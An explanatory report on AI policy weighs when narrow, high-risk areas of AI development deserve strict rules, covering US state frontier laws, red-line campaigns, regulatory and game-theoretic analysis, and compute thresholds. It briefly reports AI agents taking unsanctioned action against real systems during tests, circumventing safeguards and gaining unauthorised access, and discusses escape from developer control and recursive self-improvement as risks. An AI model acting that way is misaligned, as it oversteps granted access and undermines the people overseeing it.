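# Strict rules for narrow, high-risk areas of AI development: when they are justified and how to draw them

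## General AI rules and rules for particular areas

A government that wants to keep AI models from helping people make biological weapons can set a goal or write a prescriptive rule. A goal, such as "systems should be safe", states the result and leaves the means to the company. A prescriptive rule states exactly what the company must or must not do. For example, it might require the developer to run test X by protocol Y before releasing a model, and forbid release if the score exceeds Z. An inspector can then check compliance without first deciding whether the model is safe. Many provisions lie somewhere between the two. A requirement to "test for dangerous biological knowledge" is more specific than "be safe" but doesn't name the test. Economists who study regulation have long pointed out that neither form is cheaper in every case.

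Most law on advanced AI amounts to a general regime, meaning law that sets goals for all developers alike and mostly requires them to keep records and to assess, manage and report risk. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians think a few areas of AI development are too dangerous to leave to such a regime. They want high-risk zones, which are narrow, defined areas with their own strict rules, such as a ban, a licence or a fixed set of safeguards. People disagree about whether any area warrants such rules and whether anyone can define its boundaries precisely enough.

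Four terms recur in that dispute. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is written as a power of ten, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer cannot recall it later. Dual-use knowledge and tools can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who repair them and thieves who exploit them.

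### The general regimes in December 2026

California enacted SB 53, the first of the American state laws, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

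The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

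California's act defines what counts as a catastrophe, but it lets each developer set the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and decide what to do when a model reaches them. The developer may also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where someone's life is in imminent danger. The act does forbid developers outright from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

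A law that makes a company follow its own framework can have real force, because some companies have put real limits into theirs. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international prohibitions, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of any model above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a law turns that kind of promise into a legal duty, but only for as long as the company leaves the promise in its framework. A company under competitive pressure can loosen its threshold and stay within the law, and a company that never wrote a firm threshold has little to violate.

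SB 53 also excludes specialised models, because it covers only models with broad training data and a wide range of possible tasks. A model trained only on viral genomes would fall outside it, however dangerous the model was. California's legislators recognised part of this problem in the act's findings, where they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

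The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The governor signed the act that December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with ones closely resembling California's law and dropped the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

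Even the ban that was dropped from New York's act stated a general goal. It told companies not to release unreasonably risky models and left a court to decide afterwards which models those were. The amended act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's. It carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. It also contains one clear-cut prohibition. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the act does not make the filing depend on evidence that the model is safe. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state office that receives it can demand further information.

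Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The three states' laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same "core regulatory template". Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but the company still writes the framework, so the audit largely holds it to a standard it set itself.

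The European Union regulates the same developers through the chapter on general-purpose models in its AI Act of 2024. All of them must document their models. Those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are heavier than those most governments impose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Only 22 percent of the provisions it counted were in binding law. The EU bans certain uses of AI outright, but its general-purpose duties do not prohibit building any particular kind of model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*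 (2026) says that both European and American rules generally require developers to assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risk.

### Calls for firmer lines

The best-known demand for stricter rules is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have since signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. The organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

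The campaign's organisers offer examples of red lines but don't commit to a particular set, and they say that scientists and diplomats must settle the definitions. This probably helped to gather signatures, but it means that a signature is not evidence of support for any particular ban. The organisers also report that the same six risks came up independently in each of their workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is some evidence for drawing red lines around those risks, but people who attend a workshop about red lines may already favour them.

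Governments have not met the deadline and will not meet it in the less than four weeks left of 2026. On 24 September 2026, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the organisers and their allies were still urging governments to open negotiations. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His request suggests that no enforceable agreement was close.

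The campaigners argue that the demand is realistic because even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. They point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival powers negotiated during the Cold War. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis. The events of 2026 fit the pessimistic view better so far, although fifteen months is a short time to negotiate any treaty.

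Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. On 21 September, a group of heads of state and government published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which they cited AI systems that had circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The President of Finland's office carries the full text. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission supported it.

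The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This last function comes closest to a red line, but crossing the threshold would only lead to a meeting and would not require anyone to stop anything.

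Companies as well as governments signed the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, which President Emmanuel Macron of France brought about. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and sharing information about incidents. Developers also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

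That promise is the most concrete item in either text, and it applies to development, but as a general safeguard for every frontier model. Neither text prohibits any area of AI development or commits its signatories to negotiate a prohibition. Under the Paris text, a national authority could write a ban into the standards that companies have agreed to obey, but each country would have to do so by itself. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the declaration is too weak and contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA has its own campaign to promote, but the text supports its complaint. The missing signatories may matter more than the wording. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and most of the leading models come from those two countries.

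The firmest request of the autumn came in a September statement by AI Safety Connect and its partners, which asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. In recursive self-improvement, AI does much of the work of building its more capable successors, which then do the same. Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits on this. The signatories want to replace these limits with a common, independently verified threshold. This would be a high-risk zone in the full sense, because it singles out one kind of development and would restrict it until a stated condition is met.

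### Restricting development and restricting use

A restriction on use limits what people may do with an AI system, such as running mass surveillance, even if the system is capable of it. A restriction on development applies earlier and limits what a company may train or build. Lawmakers have so far strongly favoured restrictions on use. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concerned what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Even among the ten example red lines that the Global Call's organisers list, only two would clearly restrict development: one on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and one on systems that nobody can immediately shut down.

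The case for regulating development is that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues observe that a ban on use tends to be enforced only after harm has occurred. With an open-weight model, it may have to be enforced against anyone who has a copy. However, a ban on building a dual-use capability also denies it to people who would have used it well. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, raises a practical objection. He holds that international instruments cannot bind a US government that sees its sovereignty over AI development as a strategic necessity, so countries without frontier developers would do better to govern how people deploy models.

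Some proposals fall between general rules and rules for particular areas. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours, which developers would have to make impossible by design. For example, a system would have to refuse all help with biological weapons, whatever a user tried. Developers would have to prove before release that their systems met this standard, and the essay concedes that for many current language models they probably could not. A strictly applied red line about behaviour could therefore keep most of today's leading models off the market, a much broader restriction than its wording suggests.

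Five areas are the main candidates for strict rules. The first is biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The second is models that can attack computer systems by finding and exploiting software flaws with little human help. The third is AI that carries out AI research, which could bring about recursive self-improvement. The fourth is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It does not yet exist, and some campaigners want governments to ban its development. The fifth is uses that many people find unacceptable regardless of the model involved, such as social scoring and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

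## Deciding whether an area needs rules of its own

A dangerous area of AI development may not need rules of its own. The general regime may already control the danger, and a prescriptive rule may fail to reduce it or sacrifice too many benefits. Lawmakers can draw on regulatory theory, economics and game theory when deciding. Much of that work assumes that people can learn from failures and pay for the harm afterwards, and the case for separate rules is strongest where that assumption is false.

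### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed guide to the choice. It places goals, which it calls "principles", at one end of a spectrum and prescriptive rules at the other. Lawmakers should pick a point on that spectrum for each requirement separately, since one law can sensibly be exact about reporting and vague about safeguards.

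Four factors set the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. A rule is more attractive when people understand the risk, including the chain of events that leads to harm, and when it is clear what behaviour would reduce it. It is also more attractive when companies need legal certainty and when their interests conflict with the public's.

Someone must then fill in the detail, whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards. Schuett and colleagues would choose between them by asking who has the expertise and information, who can update the text quickly enough, whose interests match the law's aim, and whether those who delegate the task can supervise the result. Legislatures are usually the slowest to update a text. Standards bodies can also be slow, and industry may dominate them.

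The researchers applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, securing their weights and controlling their training data. They concluded that most requirements should stay abstract for now. Testing for dangerous capabilities, for example, was still "more art than science". Reporting was an exception, because a law could already list the kinds of information developers must disclose.

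They advised governments to begin with principles, to have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers follow them, and to build up regulators' own expertise urgently. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices. As good practice emerged, the law would move towards rules. The American state laws have followed the advice on principles more than the advice on close oversight, and even Illinois has yet to begin its outside audits.

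Schuett and colleagues rest their advice on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and those risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
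- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They accept that a more rule-based approach may be better if any of these is wrong. Several of them look weaker in areas where a single failure could do enormous or permanent harm.

Poor understanding and immature safeguards are good reasons not to prescribe a particular safeguard, but they don't justify letting dangerous work go ahead. A legislature that couldn't write a safety procedure for an activity may still know that it doesn't want the activity done, and so may be able to ban it. It needs to understand how the harm would come about, or it may ban the wrong thing. Starting with principles also relies on learning from early failures, which does too much harm if the first failure kills a great many people.

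The conflict between private and public interest grows with the size of the harm. Schuett and colleagues point out that the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Schuett and colleagues leave open whether this favours rules or principles, because companies can exploit loopholes in rules as well as stretch principles. But a phrase like "an acceptable level of risk" gives a company the most room for interpretation where its idea of acceptable differs most from the public's.

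The assumption that judging is easier than drafting also fails for extremely dangerous systems. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend safety cases but concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. An official who receives a safety case for such a system therefore has no sound method for assessing it, whereas an official enforcing a ban on a clearly defined activity only has to establish whether it took place.

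Schuett and colleagues thought developers could tolerate uncertainty because they were considering a handful of companies worth billions. A university group training a specialised biological model doesn't have the legal department those companies have, so it would gain more from a clear rule.

The remaining two assumptions hold. Frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, and regulators know less than the developers do. This is a reason to keep any prescriptive rule short, and to prefer banning a defined activity over dictating how engineers carry it out.

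### The cost of writing and applying a rule

In his economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by when they get their content. An authority settles the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit, and the content of a standard afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Working out the right speed takes effort in both cases. A legislator who sets a speed limit does this once, while under a standard every driver has to guess and courts have to decide case after case. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply, which makes them worthwhile for situations that come up often.

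Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $50 million to research and draft, while a standard costs $10 million. Each application then costs $1 million under the rule and $3 million under the standard. The rule saves $2 million each time, so it recovers its extra $40 million after 20 applications. With only a few frontier developers, each releasing a few major models a year, the rule could go out of date before then. On these costs alone, frontier AI seems better suited to standards.

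When a catastrophe is possible, the harm itself becomes the largest cost. If having the rule in advance lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $100 million in expectation. That is two and a half times the extra cost of drafting it, even if the situation arose only once. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can learn its content beforehand. A court that defines "unreasonable risk" after an epidemic is too late to prevent it, and the defendant may be unable to pay for the harm.

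Catastrophic risk is a reason to decide early, but the law doesn't have to be detailed. Kaplow treats the timing of a law's content separately from its level of detail. A regulator who reviews each project before it starts, for example under a licence, can decide in time without writing one formula for every case. The risk supports a fixed rule only if lawmakers can write one that catches the right projects, because a badly aimed rule can waste as much as a good one saves.

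### Harm prevented and good uses lost

A government also has to decide where to intervene, which Kaplow's comparison doesn't cover. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) addresses this question for deliberate misuse, which it divides into stages. Someone first obtains the capabilities they need, including some unrelated to AI, such as laboratory equipment. They then carry out the misuse, it causes harm, and society responds. A government can restrict the capabilities, limit the harm or punish the offender. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer intervening at the later stages, because more facts are available then. For example, when someone asks a chatbot how to break into a network, the company that runs it can't easily tell whether they are a criminal or a security engineer, but the police can later judge what they did with the answer.

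One recommendation is to restrict a capability when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the first condition, since defending against them is hard and deterring their use by threatening retaliation risks escalation. Governments therefore try to stop the weapons from spreading.

The paper's test multiplies two ratios to compare the harm a restriction prevents with the benefit it removes. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the proportion of harm the restriction removes divided by the proportion of benefit it removes. (One sentence in the paper inverts the second ratio, but the equation is right.) If the product is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

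Suppose a model brings $100 million of benefit and $50 million of harm a year, so its value ratio is 0.5. A ban removes all the benefit and all the harm, so its targetedness ratio is 1. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, so the ban does more harm than good. A filter that blocks 80 percent of the harm and 2 percent of the benefit has a targetedness ratio of 40 and a product of 20, so it is well worth having.

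A 1 percent yearly chance that someone uses the model for an attack costing $100 billion would raise the expected harm by $1 billion. The filter would still have the better ratio of harm prevented to benefit lost, at 420 against 10.5 for the ban. But the ban would have the larger net gain. It would prevent $1,050 million of harm for $100 million of lost benefit, a net gain of $950 million, while the filter would prevent $840 million for $2 million, a net gain of $838 million. A government can use the ratio to decide whether a restriction is worth having at all, but to choose between two restrictions it also has to look at how much harm each one leaves behind, which matters most when the remaining harm is catastrophic.

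In Anderljung and Hazell's cases, whether an area needs its own rules depends heavily on details. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it generated more than 40,000 candidate toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell think this justifies restrictions, such as keeping the model on the developer's own servers, logging its outputs and requiring approval for requests about highly toxic compounds. But they add that checks on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more. The researchers had used public data and software, so anyone determined enough could have built the same tool.

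Fraudulent emails aimed at particular people are a much weaker candidate. They look so much like ordinary marketing that a filter would block a lot of honest writing, and a determined fraudster could retrain an open-weight model to produce them anyway. Tools with hardly any legitimate use, such as DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people, are at the other extreme. Society would lose almost nothing from a complete ban on them, so the harm needn't be catastrophic to justify one.

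Anderljung and Hazell consider only intentional misuse, not accidents. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, there is no malicious user to identify or punish, and it may be impossible to intervene at the later stages that Anderljung and Hazell normally prefer. Their comparison of harm and benefit still applies, but the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

### Races in which nobody wants to go first

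A developer might enter an area it knows is dangerous because a rival will otherwise get there first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race mathematically. Two developers must each complete a number of steps to win a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses all its gains. If both finish together, they share the prize.

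When the prize is close, it is much larger than the revenue developers earn along the way, which simplifies the payoffs. The table shows them for s = 1.5, where skipping safety makes a developer 50 percent faster. The unit is the whole prize divided by the number of steps in a careful race. A faster race brings the prize sooner, so the payoff per unit of time is higher.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips safety |
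|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer skips safety | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

If the setback risk is 60 percent, a developer that skips safety gets 0.6 against a careful rival and 0.3 against a careless one. A careful developer gets 0.5 and 0 against the same rivals, so skipping safety is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore skip it and get 0.3 each, though they would have got 0.5 each if both had been careful.

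The lower limit of this dilemma is the risk at which two careful developers do as well as two careless ones. Careful pairs do better when 0.5 exceeds 0.5 × s × (1 − p), or when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. The upper limit depends on how developers choose. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so careful behaviour spreads only if it earns more on average against an even mix of both types. This requires 0.5 + 0 to exceed (1 − p) × (s + s/2), so p must be greater than 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the dilemma runs from a risk of about 33 percent to about 78 percent.

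With more competitors, the dilemma covers a wider range because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94 percent and the lower limit stays the same. Adding developers who start out careful and then copy their rival's last move changes neither limit.

In the top part of the range, from about 67 to 78 percent, a developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful too. Each skips safety only because it fears the other will, so an agreement that both could trust might be enough without penalties. At lower risks within the dilemma, each would gain by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

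The upper limit depends partly on the harsh assumption that a careful developer gets nothing from the prize when it faces a careless rival, even if that rival has a setback. If the careful developer won the prize after such a setback, the upper limit would fall from 78 to about 54 percent.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is only sometimes good. Below the lower limit, skipping safety is better for both racers, and a rule against it only slows them down. Real developers probably face much less than a one-in-three chance of losing everything, so the model as published could easily be used to argue against regulation. But it counts only the racers' gains and losses. The researchers also tested a version in which a setback hurts the careful rival too, and found the same limits when the prize is close, but neither version includes harm to the public.

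A small change to the payoffs accounts for harm to the public. Suppose that a careless race has a probability p of ending in a disaster that harms only outsiders, by h times the value of the prize. The risk then doesn't affect the developers' payoffs. A developer earns more by skipping safety than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (1.5 instead of 0.5) or careless (0.75 instead of 0), so developers skip safety at every level of risk. For society, a careful race is worth 1 and a careless one is worth s × (1 − p × h), so the careful race is better whenever p exceeds (1 − 1/s)/h.

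With s = 1.5 and h = 100, that limit is about 0.33 percent, a hundredth of the original figure. For a prize of $100 billion, h = 100 means a disaster costing $10 trillion. A 1 percent risk of such a disaster would be well worth avoiding for society, but it would give the developers no reason to slow down. Real developers would also suffer somewhat from a disaster, so they fall between the two versions of the model.

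The model is also a reason to doubt that small penalties work. Han and colleagues let an inspector catch careless developers, who then lose their revenue for that round. When the prize is close, losing that revenue makes almost no difference, and neither does losing revenue in later rounds. Fines on the scale of New York's would be small for a company racing for a prize worth billions. A rule has to take away the prize or the speed advantage, for instance by stopping the release or the training run.

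These results are theoretical, and the researchers give no measurements of s or p. They also find that when the prize is far away, ordinary revenue and the risk of getting caught matter much more, and strict monitoring can reduce welfare by discouraging useful risks. The model supports a strict rule where the prize is near and outsiders would bear most of the damage, but it doesn't show that any particular area of AI meets those conditions.

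### Leaving the plan to the developer

Many regulators would answer that they can make companies careful without prescribing anything. Under management-based regulation, a firm has to assess the risks of its own business and write a plan for managing them. The regulator penalises a firm that fails to produce a plan or follow it, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) says that almost all Western regulation of AI until then was management-based. California's safety frameworks are a later example.

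The approach has three advantages. A firm knows its own systems better than an official does. A duty to look for hazards, unlike a prescriptive rule, also covers hazards that nobody foresaw when the law was passed. And a firm that finds a cheaper or better safeguard can adopt it without waiting for a new law.

Specific safety rules have also run into problems in older industries. Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that their products were safe by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected that this approach did not encourage firms to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. American nuclear regulators also started with specific rules for power plants. Those rules were burdensome and failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the regulators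 moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order for AI, starting with principles and moving towards specific rules. They explain the difference by noting that the US military had developed nuclear technology first, so regulators began with more expertise than industry had.

That record is a good reason to avoid detailed instructions for operating complicated machinery, but it is much weaker evidence against narrow prohibitions. While regulators relaxed their instructions for running reactors, governments kept a separate and far stricter system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, with a treaty and international inspections. An industry can have strict rules for a small part of its work and flexible rules for the rest.

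Management-based regulation is also weakest where a plan can meet every formal requirement and still be inadequate. A regulator can address this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Under a safety-case regime, officials presume that a system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which the developer must show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million. They also report criticism that safety cases create false confidence because adequate ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

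In an area where nobody knows how to meet such a demanding standard, applying it strictly would effectively ban development, while applying it loosely would lead officials to approve dangerous systems on weak arguments. The legislature could more honestly restrict the area openly until better methods existed, which would also be easier for companies to plan around.

### Making society harder to harm

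The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to restrictions on more fundamental grounds. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recommends resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It develops a proposal from their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*.

They consider a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Restricting what an AI company may build or release clearly has the first two.

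Kapoor and Narayanan think that such restrictions will also fail. Nuclear controls have worked to some degree because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheaper could undo all of these controls. The damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences in the meantime.

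Software security is their best example. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match. Governments didn't ban these tools, and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, used them to find and repair flaws. Companies also paid outsiders to report more. In biology, an attacker who gets advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would help against any attacker, whether or not they use AI.

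In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, which they think makes preparation more urgent. They also grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they favour a broad range of defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise recommends building society's resilience, and notes that many approaches concentrate on AI capabilities and how developers make them available.

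The case for resilience is convincing wherever society can absorb a first attack and repair the damage. Anderljung and Hazell's test leads to a similar conclusion, because they restrict a capability only after looking for a later point to intervene. The two sides disagree where no good later point exists. A society can't adapt after a disaster it doesn't survive, and it can adapt only slowly after one that kills millions. Past failures in software security can't settle how to handle such disasters, because people could recover from those failures.

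Resilience also depends on governments doing a great deal of work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record "underwhelming" and blame its slow and complicated procedures. Until that work is done, a restriction that delays a capability by a few months may be quite valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point for pre-release testing, which can give defenders time to prepare.

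Their objection to open-ended powers is harder to dismiss. They ask people who want restrictions to say exactly where the restrictions would stop. A narrow zone defined in advance by ordinary statute meets that demand better than a general power to block dangerous models, and it doesn't bypass democratic procedures. Its supporters still have to show that it can be enforced, which they can't do if thousands of people in dozens of countries can do the forbidden work cheaply.

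### Questions for each area

There are two main ways for an area to earn rules of its own. A failure there could be so large or permanent that society can't rely on correcting it afterwards, or the activity could have so little legitimate use that banning it costs almost nothing. In either case, the rule must also be workable and must add something to existing law. These questions bring the tests together:

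- Severity: could a single failure do more damage than the people responsible could ever pay for?
- Irreversibility: if the first safeguard failed, could people still stop the harm or recover from it?
- Incentives: would outsiders bear most of the harm, and would competition push even cautious developers to take the risk?
- Alternatives: is there a better place to intervene, such as the sale of materials, the repair of vulnerable systems or the punishment of offenders?
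- Separability: can a rule pick out the dangerous work and leave most useful work alone?
- Durability: can few enough people do the work that a rule would bind most of them, for long enough to matter?
- Existing law: do the general rules cover these developers at all, and would they stop the dangerous project or only require the company to write about it?

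## Deciding what marks the boundary

Once a government decides that an area needs its own rules, it has to choose a trigger, the property that determines whether the rules cover a project. Two legislatures that fear the same danger can choose different triggers and end up regulating almost entirely different projects.

### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that don't need regulating for the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. It should be precise, so that people can tell clearly whether it applies, and practicable, so that they can tell with little effort from information they normally have. It should also make sense to people without expert knowledge and be flexible enough to survive technical progress. Some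 of these requirements have a basis in law. EU law forbids measures that go further than their aims require, and American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.

The term "artificial intelligence" does badly on the criteria in this list. Most definitions of it include programs that play board games, which need no regulation. Some cover only systems that achieve their goals, so they exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett proposes that lawmakers instead name the source of the risk, which may be a technique (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do).

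Schuett rates all three as precise, understandable and practicable, but all of them miss some systems the rules should cover, and only applications avoid covering systems they shouldn't. Capabilities are the most flexible, since a law about what a system can do needn't change when engineers find a new way to build it. Schuett calls these ratings subjective, and his examples of capabilities are easy to judge, such as whether a robot can move objects. A model's ability to help design a virus is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree.

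He recommends combining elements, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). This reduces over-inclusion, but he doesn't discuss how each condition joined by "and" also adds a way to avoid the law. The police force in his example could avoid it by buying a system that learned without labels. Joining conditions with "or" covers more dangerous projects, but also more harmless ones.

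California's SB 53 adds some useful tests. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year. According to the text on AGORA, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first test is crucial for a restriction on development. If officials can only tell whether a model crosses the boundary after it is finished, they can still stop its release, but not its development.

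### Training compute

One advantage of using training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Two of these produce a prediction and four calculate how to correct it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure listed by the research institute Epoch AI.

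Outsiders have a harder time measuring training compute because many companies don't publish it. Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their test scores. When tested on models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also found 22 models that probably used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, but it couldn't confidently rule out that they used more.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, because models above that line are presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. A lower line, 10²³, helps determine whether a model that generates language, images or video counts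 as general-purpose. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²² earlier the same year, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A tenfold change within months suggests that nobody had found a natural place for the line.

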